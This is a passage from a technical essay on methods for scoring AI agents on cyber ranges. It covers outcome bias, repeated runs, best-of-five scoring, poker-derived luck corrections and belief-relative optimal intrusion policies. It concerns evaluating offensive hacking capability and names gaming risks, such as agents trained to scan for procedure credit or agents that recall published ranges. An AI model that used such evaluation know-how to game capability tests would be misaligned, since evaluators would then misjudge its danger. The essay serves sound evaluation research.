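AISI also reports how many of the 32 steps an agent completed on average. This gives partial credit for runs that stop early, so it can distinguish between agents that never finish. But it doesn't count the resources an agent used, so an agent that completes 22 steps after a long series of dead ends gets the same credit as one that completes them directly.

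*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) counts a challenge as solved if the agent succeeds in any of five attempts. In 17 of the challenges, the agent attacks a single host with a known vulnerability. Seven have several hosts, and the agent isn't told how many are vulnerable. In some of these, only one is vulnerable, much as in the example network. Five more require the agent to go through one host to reach another, and in the last three, a firewall protects a vulnerable web application. The agent has 80 steps for a single-host challenge and 150 for the others.

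The agent must prove that it got in by retrieving a flag, a unique piece of text that appears on the host only after a successful exploit. This prevents an agent from getting credit for a success it falsely reports. The overall score is a weighted sum of the challenges solved. A challenge solved once in five attempts counts the same as one solved in all five, and a run of ten steps counts the same as a run of 150.

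### Outcome bias

People also judge decisions by their results, even when they have been told everything the decision-maker knew, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in a series of experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey told them to rate the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it.

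In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, ratings differed by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. The design probably reduced the measured effect, because each student saw both versions and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

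Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 participants only one version of the bypass case. The gap in ratings between the success and failure versions was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, the gap was still 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

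Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Baron and Hershey kept it out of their results by stating the probabilities. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects, so a judge who avoids one may still show the other.

Baron and Hershey found that participants rating decisions about gambles for money thought better of a choice if the rejected option would have turned out badly. An evaluator with an attack graph can see how the rejected option would have turned out. If an agent scans and the flaw turns out to be in A, the evaluator knows that trying A at once would have saved 1, and may think less of the scan even though it was the right decision.

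Taking results into account is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge knows less than the person who decided, a bad result is some evidence that the person had reason to expect it. On a cyber range, though, the evaluator usually has the agent's full log and knows far more about the network than the agent did. The evaluator mainly lacks knowledge of what the model learned in training, which might give the agent a good reason to prefer one host.

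### Repeating the test on a fixed network

A single run of the example network gives the worse policy the better score 70% of the time. Repeating the test, the usual response to such a noisy result, helps only if the source of the noise can change between runs. On a fixed range it can't, because the flaw stays in the same place.

Suppose the flaw is in A. In ten runs, the agent that tries A first has a cost of 6 every time, a perfect score, and the agent that scans has a cost of 7 every time. Neither agent's results vary, so the standard error across the ten runs would be zero. The evaluator would seem to have overwhelming evidence for the worse policy. If the flaw is in B instead, the agent that tries A first has a cost of 10 every time. The ranking is then right, but the gap of 3 is fifteen times the true difference of 0.2.

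More generally, suppose an evaluator draws *m* networks at random and runs the agent *n* times on each. The variance of the agent's average cost is

*B* ÷ *m* + *R* ÷ (*m* × *n*)

Here *B* is the variance between networks and *R* is the variance between runs on the same network. More runs per network reduce only the *R* term. For the agent that tries A first, *R* is 0 and *B* is 0.7 × 0.3 × 4² = 3.36, because its cost differs by 4 between the two locations of the flaw. With 100 runs in total, the standard error is 0.58 for ten runs on each of ten networks and 0.18 for one run on each of 100 networks.

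Repetition does help when attempts can fail by chance, because *R* is then above zero. AISI's ten attempts are therefore useful evidence of how reliably a model gets through The Last Ones, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on a network with weaknesses in other places. Developers who tune an agent on a fixed range also risk teaching it only where the flaw is.

Even with a new network for every run, detecting a small difference between the agents takes a long time. The scanning agent's cost is always 7, so all the noise comes from the other agent, whose cost has a standard deviation of √3.36, or about 1.83. After *n* runs, the standard error of that agent's average cost is 1.83 ÷ √*n*, which takes 336 runs to fall to 0.1, half the true difference. At AgentCyberRange's limit of two hours per run, 336 runs in a row would take four weeks.

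At that point, the evaluator has only an even chance of measuring a difference of at least two standard errors. An 80% chance requires about 680 runs. A difference of 0.2 may be too small to matter in practice, but the number of runs required grows with the square of the noise, and real runs have many more sources of noise than this example.

### Taking the best of several attempts

Scoring an agent by its best attempt makes things worse, because it rewards variance. Suppose an evaluator draws five networks, runs the agent once on each and keeps the lowest cost:

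| First action | Average cost | Average lowest cost in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 7 | 7 |
| Try A | 7.2 | 6.01 |
| Try B | 8.8 | 6.67 |

The agent that tries A first fails to achieve a cost of 6 only if the flaw is in B all five times, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The scanning agent has the best policy and never does badly, but it also never has a lucky run, so even the agent that tries B first, by far the worst of the three on average, now beats it.

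PACEbench records success instead of cost and uses the same challenge for all five attempts, so the effect is a little different. Suppose each attempt on the example network has a budget of 7, the flaw stays in place throughout, and the agent remembers nothing between attempts. A third agent tosses a coin each time to choose its first host.

| First action | Success in one attempt | Success in any of five |
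|---|---|---|
| Scan | 100% | 100% |
| Try A | 70% | 70% |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 50% | 97% |

The agent that tries A first gains nothing from repetition because it makes the same choice every time. The agent that tosses a coin ignores the odds, yet with repeated attempts it overtakes the agent that follows them and comes close to the one that scans. Language models fall somewhere between always making the same choice and tossing a coin, since their output is partly random. Liu, Huang and colleagues chose a setting that makes the output more random, to encourage varied strategies.

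Counting a model as successful if any of its five attempts works is reasonable when the question is whether it can break in at all. An attacker who can start again needs to succeed only once, so a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five is dangerous in a way that a model that never succeeds is not. But failed attempts still have consequences for the attacker, and the score leaves them out. It measures what the model can do with persistence and is only weak evidence of its judgement.

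### Subtracting luck

An evaluator can reduce the number of runs by removing some of the luck from each one. At every chance event, it works out how much the result changed the agent's expected total cost, and subtracts that change from the final cost. In the example, an agent about to try A has an expected total of 7.2:

| Attempt on A | Actual cost | Change due to chance | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
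| Works | 6 | 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 | 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 |
| Fails | 10 | 10 − 7.2 = +2.8 | 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 |

One agent always scores 7.2. The other scans first, and its expected total is 7 both before and after the scan, wherever the flaw is, so there is nothing to correct. One run of each is enough to rank them correctly.

The general formula is

corrected cost = actual cost − Σ [*W*(result) − average *W*]

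where the sum runs over the chance events in the run. *W*(result) is the evaluator's estimate of the final cost given how the event turned out, and average *W* is the mean of these estimates over every way it could have turned out, weighted by probability.

Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) prove in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that the corrected score has the right average even if the estimates are wrong. Each bracket averages zero over the possible results, whatever numbers the evaluator uses for *W*, so the corrections cancel out in the long run. Better estimates only make the score less noisy. If the estimates are exact, no other unbiased score based on the same known probabilities has a lower variance. The proof covers single agents and games between several players.

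Suppose the evaluator wrongly estimates that a failed attempt on A leads to a total of 9 instead of 10. The average of *W* is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. The corrected total is 6.9 for a run in which the attempt works and 7.9 for a run in which it fails. The average is still 0.7 × 6.9 + 0.3 × 7.9 = 7.2. The standard deviation falls from 1.83 to 0.46, so the evaluator needs 21 runs instead of 336.

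Errors in the probabilities are more serious because more runs don't reveal them. If the evaluator wrongly thinks the flaw is equally likely to be in A or B, the agent that tries A first gets a corrected cost of 8 in every run, so the scores are consistent even though they are wrong.

The same problem arises with an agent's own unreliability. Suppose an agent carries out an exploit correctly 80% of the time and the evaluator assumes 95%. The correction then counts too many of its failures as bad luck and makes the agent look better than it is. Zinkevich and colleagues' method lets the evaluator correct only for events whose probabilities it knows. The score is then noisier but still unbiased.

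On a fixed range, the correction works if someone drew the network at random with known probabilities. The agent that tries A first then scores 7.2 in all ten runs, even though its actual result never changes. If someone designed the range by hand, there are no known probabilities, so the evaluator has to justify the ones it uses.

### What poker players learned

Researchers developed these corrections for poker, where it takes a very long time to tell skill from luck. In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan had two trivial programs play 100,000 hands against each other, one that always called and one that always raised. Neither had a long-run advantage, yet one finished about 2,600 small bets ahead (a small bet is the fixed stake in the early rounds).

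Billings and Kan had first tried the poker equivalent of the hindsight-optimal route. From 2001, their group compared each decision with the best one for a player who could see everyone's cards. They found this an unreliable guide to future results, because it penalised players for losing with good hands to hidden better ones. It was also biased, because players could score higher by folding some slightly profitable hands early to avoid later comparisons with a player who could see every card.

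Their replacement, DIVAT (2006), compares both players' betting with the same sensible standard strategy. It scores each player on the difference in expected winnings and leaves out the swings caused by the cards. In one hand they analyse, a player called Alfred has the better cards until the last card gives his opponent the best possible hand, and he loses 11 small bets. DIVAT still rates his decisions 1.2 to 1.5 small bets better than hers, depending on the version.

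DIVAT also changed the interpretation of a match of about 7,000 hands between a human expert and a program. The expert won more than four times what DIVAT attributed to his play. Partway through, a long losing streak led him to stop and change his style. The DIVAT analysis indicated that the streak was almost entirely bad luck but that the change was still a good decision, although he went on losing for a while afterwards.

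DIVAT corrects for the cards but not for the players' own random choices, and good poker players have to be unpredictable. AIVAT, which Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, introduced, uses a program's known probabilities for each action to treat those choices as chance events too. It also averages over the other private cards the program could have held. The reported savings are:

| Method and test | Reduction in noise | Hands needed without correction |
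|---|---|---|
| DIVAT, in five kinds of match (Billings and Kan) | Variance 4.3 to 7.5 times lower | 4.3 to 7.5 times as many |
| DIVAT, expert against a program (Zinkevich and colleagues) | Standard deviation down from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets | 7.2 times as many |
| AIVAT with rough value estimates, programs only (Burch and colleagues) | Standard deviation 68% lower | About 10 times as many |
| AIVAT with better value estimates, against professionals (Burch and colleagues) | Standard deviation 85% lower | 44 times as many |

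The last row comes from DeepStack, a poker program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. In a separate series of 28 matches, each played until one side had no chips left, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, so the results alone did not show which side was better. Using AIVAT, Burch and colleagues estimated that DeepStack had a 59% chance of winning a match, give or take 1.8 percentage points.

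Intrusion tests probably can't match these savings. Poker uses a known deck, so the probability of every card is known exactly. The probabilities are also known in a simulator that draws its own networks and attempt results, but not in a range running real software, because nobody knows exactly how often a given exploit will work. The agent's own choices are also harder to correct for. A developer can compute the probability of the exact text a language model wrote, but the correction requires the probability of the resulting command, which many different texts could produce.

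### Value estimates fitted to the results

The proof that wrong estimates do no harm holds only if the evaluator chooses the estimates without looking at the results. To show what happens otherwise, Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against human professionals and adjusted the value estimates until the corrected scores varied as little as possible.

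All 14 players then appeared to have won more than 2 big blinds (forced bets) per hand, when poker players consider even 0.1 immense. They can't all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. When Kim and Sandholm then fitted the estimates to the statistical test itself, they could make any of the players appear to have won or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way.

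In the example network, when the attempt on A works, the corrected cost is 6 + 0.3*g*, where *g* is the evaluator's estimate of the extra cost of a failure. The true value of *g* is 4, which gives a corrected cost of 7.2. An evaluator who has seen the success and wants the agent to look good can set *g* to 1 and report 6.3, which is better than scanning. Setting *g* to 10 gives a corrected cost of 9. If the evaluator had fixed *g* at 10 in advance, a failure would have scored 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 3, and the probability-weighted average would still have been 7.2.

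An evaluator can make this mistake honestly, because choosing the estimates that make the scores least noisy sounds like good practice, and earlier work on poker recommended it. Kim and Sandholm advise fixing the estimates before observing the evaluation data, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule.

Honest estimates can also be too inaccurate to help. When Kim and Sandholm trained theirs on a small part of the data and tested them on the rest, the standard error of Pluribus's win rate was 99 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 88 for the plain winnings, so the correction had added noise. Giving less weight to hands where the estimates were uncertain reduced the standard error to 75. They report that this requires 43% fewer hands than their unweighted version, but the saving is about 27% compared with no correction. The weighting can also introduce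 some bias.

### The case for scoring results

A strong advantage of plain results is that, with enough different test networks, average cost ranks agents correctly without value estimates or the probabilities behind the draws. The failures described above don't count against average cost itself, because they come from using too few networks, keeping only the best attempt, or averaging a ratio of costs, which can reverse the ranking however many runs there are. An evaluator who corrects for luck should also report the uncorrected average, since a large gap between the corrected and uncorrected averages that persists over many runs suggests that the probabilities are wrong.

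Results are also hard to game, because an agent either gets the flag or doesn't, however persuasively it explains itself. A score for good procedure is easier to raise without improving the agent's decisions. If evaluators reward scanning, for example, a developer can train an agent to scan before every attempt, even though scanning in the example network is a mistake whenever the agent is more than 75% sure where the flaw is.

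For some purposes, the score should reflect results, including those due to luck. A company that loses its customer records suffers the same harm whether the intruder chose well or guessed. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often it gets in and how quickly. An agent that gambles and succeeds 70% of the time is a serious threat, even if a more careful one would have succeeded every time. Decision quality matters more to someone who wants to predict how the agent will do elsewhere or find out what a developer could improve.

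Often the alternative to scoring results is to have a person read the log and rate the decisions, but outcome bias affects these ratings too. In Aiyer and colleagues' experiment, even people who rejected the use of outcomes gave lower ratings after a failure, so telling the judge to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough. Withholding the result is safer. If the log stops just before the first attempt on A, it is the same wherever the flaw is, so the rating can't depend on what happened next. The judge shouldn't have the attack graph either, because it shows which host would have worked.

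## Whose beliefs define the best policy

A judge who can't see the result or the attack graph still needs to know what the agent could reasonably have expected. In the example network, that is the 0.7 probability that the flaw is in A. The information-relative optimum is undefined until someone sets this probability, and a small change to it can reverse the verdict. If the probability is 0.8, trying A first has an expected cost of 10 − 4 × 0.8 = 6.8, compared with 7 for scanning first. For the same actions as before, the agent that scans now has a decision regret of 0.2 and the agent that tries A has none.

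The 0.7 comes from the rules of the example. In a realistic case, someone has to assign a probability to every network the agent might be facing. Hoffmann wanted this initial belief to capture what real hackers know, which varies between kinds of hackers, but in 2015 still saw no settled way to obtain it. Later work has supplied network generators, estimates from data and experts, and ways of asking an agent what it believes, but there is still no accepted method.

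The choice of belief depends partly on which intruder the test is meant to represent. Simon and colleagues distinguish white-box tests, which give the tester complete information, from grey-box tests, which give partial information to imitate an insider, and black-box tests, which give none. In a white-box test, the belief puts all its probability on the actual network, so the information gap is zero. A black-box test does not specify which belief to use, because even an intruder who has never seen a network expects some arrangements more than others.

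### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Philosophers have a similar problem when they ask whether someone who lacked information acted rightly. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor treating a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. Scanning in the example network is a similar choice, because the agent knows beforehand that a scan is never part of the shortest route.

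Derek Parfit distinguished three standards for judging an act wrong in *On What Matters*, as *Not knowing everything that matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine explains. An act is wrong relative to the facts if it would be wrong for someone who knew everything relevant. It is wrong relative to the evidence if it would be wrong assuming that what the evidence supports is true, and wrong relative to the agent's beliefs if it would be wrong assuming that those beliefs are true.

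These standards can disagree completely. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for A, the agent believes 0.9, and the flaw is in fact in A:

| First action | By the facts | By the evidence | By the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Try A | Right | Wrong | Right |

An evaluator who uses the hindsight-optimal route judges the agent by the facts. One who uses the information-relative optimum judges the agent by the evidence if the evaluator's initial belief reflects what the evidence supports, but by the agent's own beliefs if the evaluator uses the agent's probabilities.

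In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) accepts that people use all three standards for different purposes. Looking back at the facts helps the doctor learn which drug to use next time. The evidence shows whether her decision was rational, and her beliefs show whether she was conscientious. Mason argues that moral rightness depends on what is best given the uncertainty, while Fred Feldman holds that the right act is still the one that would actually turn out best. An evaluator can leave this dispute unsettled but needs to state which standard a score uses.

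The Philosophers' Magazine considers replacing Parfit's several senses of "wrong" with a single one and asking what would be wrong "given only" certain information. It rejects this because a few facts can't settle what someone ought to do. For example, whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it freely. An evaluator faces the same difficulty when asking what an agent should do given only its observations. The initial belief resolves it by assigning probabilities to everything the agent hasn't observed.

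### Four sources of an initial belief

Suppose an evaluator consults four sources about the example network and gets four different answers:

| Source | Probability that the flaw is in A | Expected cost of trying A | Best first action | Regret of an agent that scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range generator | 0.7 | 7.2 | Scan | 0 |
| Statistics from real networks | 0.8 | 6.8 | Try A | 0.2 |
| Human testers | 0.6 | 7.6 | Scan | 0 |
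| The agent itself | 0.9 | 6.4 | Try A | 0.6 |

The generator's distribution is the easiest to defend because, when software draws the networks, its probabilities determine the agent's average performance over many runs. Decision regret then measures what the agent actually lost on those networks. This measure is fair only if the agent knows the distribution, either because the evaluator has stated it or because the agent has practised on earlier draws.

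A good score on generated networks may not carry over to real ones. *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a generator that sets each machine's attributes using a pattern based on expert knowledge, so its distribution partly reflects human judgement. Sarraute used a generator to test his planning model and acknowledged that it was not realistic on an industrial scale.

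A hand-built range has no generator distribution, and its designers need it to have a way in, so they may plant flaws where a real network would have none. In the example network, an agent that fails on A can be sure that B has a flaw. A real network might instead have a 70% chance of a flaw in A and an independent 30% chance of one in B. An intruder that fails on A would then still have only a 30% chance of finding a flaw in B, and may do better to give up. An agent that has learned from ranges that there is always a way in would keep trying.

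If the belief comes from statistics on real networks, the score estimates how well the agent would choose on similar networks. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) describes an attacker who uses data to calculate how likely each observation is for a given operating system or program. The evaluator must still find out how common each configuration is. Hoffmann suggests starting from the output of common scanning scripts. But if the belief already includes the results of a scan, the evaluator can't judge whether that scan was worth running.

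Statistics also go out of date. In Sarraute's model of software updates, a program has a fixed chance each day of staying as it is, moving to the next version or jumping to the latest one. Small errors in these rates compound over time. A flaw with a 1% chance of being fixed each day has a 74% chance of surviving 30 days, but with a 2% chance per day this falls to 55%. Sarraute calls the approach very simplistic, partly because it treats programs as independent. Sarraute and colleagues later let one program's version depend on the versions of others, but they still assumed that each machine updates independently and described the result as "still not realistic". If a company updates its machines centrally, finding one outdated machine makes it more likely that the others are outdated too.

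An evaluator can use human testers' judgement to compare the agent's choices with what professionals would expect. According to *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), testers can't see inside the system, so they make assumptions about how it is built and how it should respond, then investigate anything that doesn't fit. They have expectations, but not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

Researchers have sometimes taken their probabilities from very few people. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) bases the chances of success and detection on evaluations by penetration-testing professionals, and gives a network scan a 90% chance of working and a 20% chance of being detected. *Agent-based (BDI) modeling for automation of penetration testing* (2019) uses its first author's experience to give one type of attack a 50% chance of success in its remote form and 30% in its local form. These figures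 describe single actions, so they don't show how a failure on one host should change the agent's expectations about another.

If the best policy is computed from the agent's own stated probabilities, the score measures only whether its choices fit its beliefs. An agent that was certain, against all the evidence, that the flaw was in B would get a perfect score for trying B. The evaluator also has to ask the agent for its probabilities, because its text record may not contain any.

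The evaluator must use the same probabilities for the optimum and for the agent's average cost, whatever their source. Suppose the flaw is in A in 90% of the test networks, but the evaluator assumes 70% when computing the optimum. An agent that always tries A then averages 6.4 and appears to beat the optimum of 7. To correct this, the evaluator can average the runs with the flaw in A separately from those with the flaw in B, then weight the two averages by 0.7 and 0.3. The agent's expected cost is then 7.2.

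For a generated range, the generator's distribution is the natural choice. For a hand-built range, calculating regret over an interval of plausible beliefs is safer. Scanning is best at every probability from 0.25 to 0.75, so an evaluator who can narrow the probability only to between 0.5 and 0.7 can conclude that trying A is a mistake, with a regret between 0.2 and 1. If the plausible interval is 0.6 to 0.9, the evaluator can't call either choice a mistake.

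### Separating calibration from choice

An agent's stated probabilities are a poor standard, but they can help to explain its regret. Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 for A:

| Agent's probability for A | First action | Regret by the evidence | Regret by its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Scan | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Try A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | Try A | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Scan | 0 | 0.6 |

Both agents that try A lose 0.2, but for different reasons. The one that believes 0.7 has a good estimate but makes the wrong choice given that estimate, while the one that believes 0.9 acts correctly on its belief but has a bad estimate. The agent that believes 0.9 and scans makes both mistakes, and it takes the action the evidence supports only because they cancel out.

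In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each language model a series of nine coding contracts, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining each one. It could complete about half of the contracts, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its own failures, but its decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may behave differently.

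Beliefs don't always explain choices so well. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions such as whether an asset's price would rise, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer, search for more information or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. They answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market data, yet their stated probabilities barely changed. If the beliefs and options stay the same, the best choice should too. But the stated probabilities were also less accurate than a simple baseline forecast, so the models' choices weren't the only problem.

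To separate the two kinds of error on a cyber range, an evaluator can ask the agent for its probabilities before each action. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent attaches to every action its confidence that the whole run will succeed. This avoids having to decide which individual steps are correct when many paths could work. But in the example network every agent eventually succeeds, so the right answer would always be 100%, whatever the agent thought about A and B. To assess the route, the evaluator should instead ask the agent where it thinks the flaw is and how likely its next attempt is to work.

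The evaluator can then check the agent's calibration, meaning whether events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a nearly constant prediction can be calibrated but useless. Suppose visible clues put the probability of A at 0.9 in half of the networks and 0.5 in the other half. An agent that ignores the clues and always says 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it scans in every network, including those where it should try A, so its average regret is 0.3.

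The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), does detect this weakness. Lower scores are better, and the agent that ignores the clues scores 0.21, while one that uses them scores 0.17. The evaluator can score the agent's choice of action separately by finding the best action under the agent's stated belief and calculating the chosen action's regret under that belief.

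However, the agent's answers may be unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence helps to rank cases but needs correction before it can be treated as a probability. The paper also suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

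This is a reason to ask before the agent chooses, but the question may change the choice. When Aggarwal asked models to judge whether a question was knowable before they acted, they labelled it unknowable 90% of the time and answered only 0.4% of those questions. An evaluator can avoid influencing the agent by giving a copy of it the same log, asking the copy for its probabilities and keeping the answer out of the real run. The copy's answer may still not match whatever drove the original agent's choice.

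Inferring a model's beliefs without asking it has problems too. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) extracts a model's hypotheses and has a separate judge turn them into probabilities. The resulting scores suggest overconfidence, but it could come from either the model or the judge.

### Knowledge from training

The evaluator's belief may also leave out things the agent has good reason to believe. A language model's training data probably includes a lot about which programs tend to have flaws and how companies arrange their networks. If A runs a program that is often vulnerable, the agent may be right to give it a probability of 0.85. An evaluator who uses 0.7 would then wrongly mark trying A as a mistake. If the agent reliably did better on average than the supposed optimum over many generated networks, that would be a sign that it has information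 the evaluator's belief omits.

An agent that remembers a published range is an extreme case. If its training data described the solution, it could go straight to the right host at a cost of 6 and beat the optimum of 7. Judged by the evidence it had, it would be right to do so, since a reliable memory is evidence. But the evaluator would learn little about how it chooses on an unfamiliar network. On a fixed range, the evaluator may be unable to tell this agent from one that guessed A.

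Preventing such memories is easier than including them in the belief, which would require knowing what the model remembers. Aggarwal used only questions dated after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. A range builder can keep the range private or move the flaw before each run. If the builder moves it at random with known probabilities, those probabilities also supply the distribution that the hand-built range lacked.

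### The limits of computation

Even when everyone agrees on the belief, the information-relative optimum assumes an agent with unlimited computation. Finding it for the example network takes only a few sums. But if each of 20 hosts has 18 possible configurations, as the single machine in Sarraute and colleagues' small example does, the network has about 10²⁵ possible combinations. No real agent could compare every policy for such a network, so some decision regret may remain however well the agent is designed.

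Mason similarly objects to judging people by the standard of full rationality. She finds that standard too demanding and adds that fully rational agents would never end up in the situations real agents face. She instead proposes the standard of a reasonable agent, who is rational enough and good enough at estimating probabilities.

An evaluator could make this idea precise by choosing a planning program and limiting its computation. Decision regret then has two parts: the agent's expected cost minus the program's, and the program's expected cost minus the information-relative optimum. The first part is negative if the agent does better than the program. The split depends on the program and the limit, so the evaluator should report both.

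Thinking can also be part of the cost, especially when the evaluator counts tokens. Suppose an agent in the example network needs 0.3 units of thought to work out that scanning is best. Its total cost is then 7.3, higher than the average of 7.2 for trying A without thinking. Mason notes that calculating expected utility can be self-defeating if it is too difficult or takes too long, and that a rule of thumb is sometimes better.

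Limited computation doesn't excuse a wrong choice in a network as small as the example, where an agent has enough computing power to do better. If the agent chooses well in small networks and its regret appears only in large ones, limited computation becomes a more plausible explanation, though it may also be losing track of a longer record.

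## Computing or bounding the best achievable score

An evaluator who has settled on a belief may still be unable to compute the information-relative optimum, because exact methods fail on networks of only a few machines. On larger networks, the evaluator can find a good but possibly suboptimal policy and compute lower and upper bounds on the optimum.

### Why exact solutions fail

In Sarraute and colleagues' small example, a machine the attacker doesn't control has 18 possible configurations, and being under the attacker's control is a nineteenth possibility. For *n* such machines there are 19ⁿ combinations, plus one state for an abandoned attack:

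| Machines | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 362 |
| 3 | 6,860 |
| 5 | About 2.5 million |
| 10 | About 6 trillion |

Each of these machines has only two programs and one protection. Real machines have far more, so a planner that lists every state runs out of memory before it starts planning.

Planning is harder still, because a policy needs an action for every belief the agent might reach, not just for every state. In the small example, two scans and two exploits reveal something about a machine. Each may be untried, successful or unsuccessful, so each machine has up to 3⁴ = 81 possible records, although some can't occur. Ten machines together have up to about 10¹⁹.

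Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Nobody knows a fast method that works on all of them, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The result also measures difficulty relative to the number of states, which is already enormous for a network.

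This is a worst case for POMDPs in general, and intrusion may be easier. In Sarraute and colleagues' model, the configuration fully determines the result of every action, and some hidden details, such as the operating system, never change. They hoped someone would build solvers that used this structure. In their tests they used SARSOP, then a leading general solver, which saves work by planning for a selection of beliefs and approximating the rest.

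### Solving one machine at a time

Sarraute and colleagues solve a POMDP only for single machines and combine the results. They treat the network as a set of subnetworks separated by firewalls. Inside a subnetwork every machine can connect to every other, so an attacker who controls one machine there no longer has to get through the firewall to reach the rest. Their algorithm works at four levels:

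1. **The whole network.** The algorithm splits the network wherever all routes to one part pass through a single subnetwork. It adds the value of attacking that part to the reward for breaking into the subnetwork in front of it.
2. **Groups of subnetworks with several routes between them.** For each valuable subnetwork, the algorithm tries every path and keeps the best.
3. **One subnetwork.** The algorithm chooses which machine to attack first through the firewall.
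4. **One machine.** SARSOP solves the POMDP for that machine, and the algorithm stores the answer in case it needs it again.

The split at the top level is exact, but the next two levels simplify the attack. If the best paths to two valuable subnetworks share a step, the algorithm counts the effort for that step twice. It also commits to one machine in each subnetwork, whereas a better attacker might first try a single reliable exploit on every machine. Both simplifications make the attack look less rewarding, so the algorithm never overestimates the best achievable score, provided that the single-machine solutions aren't overestimates.

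The test network had an exposed area, a sensitive area and a tree of user subnetworks, based on a network that Core Security used for testing. The attack started 50 days after the network's configuration was last known. On networks of up to six machines, Sarraute and colleagues could also run SARSOP on the whole problem, and they compared its policy with the decomposition's over 2,000 simulated attacks. The decomposition's policy achieved an attack value 1.96% lower than SARSOP's on average and 14.1% lower in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the decomposition finished within 37 seconds.

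These encouraging results don't show how good the attacks on large networks are. The average loss rose from −1.14% with one machine to 4.37% with six, and nobody could measure it with 100. With one machine the two methods solve the same problem, so the −1.14% is presumably noise and suggests how far off the other figures might be. The loss is also measured against SARSOP's approximate policy, so the loss relative to the true optimum could be larger.

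### Contingent planning

*Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018) simplifies the problem differently, by leaving out the probabilities. The planner is given the possible configurations but not how likely each one is. It searches for a plan tree, which branches whenever the intruder observes something. Every branch must end either at the target or at a point where the planner can prove that no route is left. A plan can't meet the second condition by steering the intruder into an avoidable dead end. The intruder's actions never change the configurations, so a target that is out of reach at the end of a branch was out of reach from the start.

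In the example network, such a planner would have only the information that the flaw is in A or B. It could produce valid plans that start by scanning, by trying A or by trying B, but it couldn't use the 0.7 to choose among them. An evaluator who has the probabilities can still use them afterwards to calculate a plan's average cost.

The planner assumes that every hop it hasn't ruled out is open and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path to a target. It then scans the first machine on that path for whichever property matters to the most potential weaknesses and tries the exploits that match. After gaining control of the machine, it recalculates the path.

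Shmaryahu and colleagues built models from scans of two organisations' networks. Planning took 116 seconds for 35 hosts and 3,270 seconds for 95. (They also give 3,270 as the number of nodes in the second plan, so one of these figures may be a slip.) SARSOP couldn't handle networks of this size, so they sampled tiny ones from the same data to compare the two approaches:

| Machines / programs / vulnerabilities | Reward, POMDP policy | Reward, contingent plan | Shortfall | Seconds, POMDP | Seconds, contingent |
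|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 4 / 6 | 291 | 256 | 12% | 0.75 | 0.009 |
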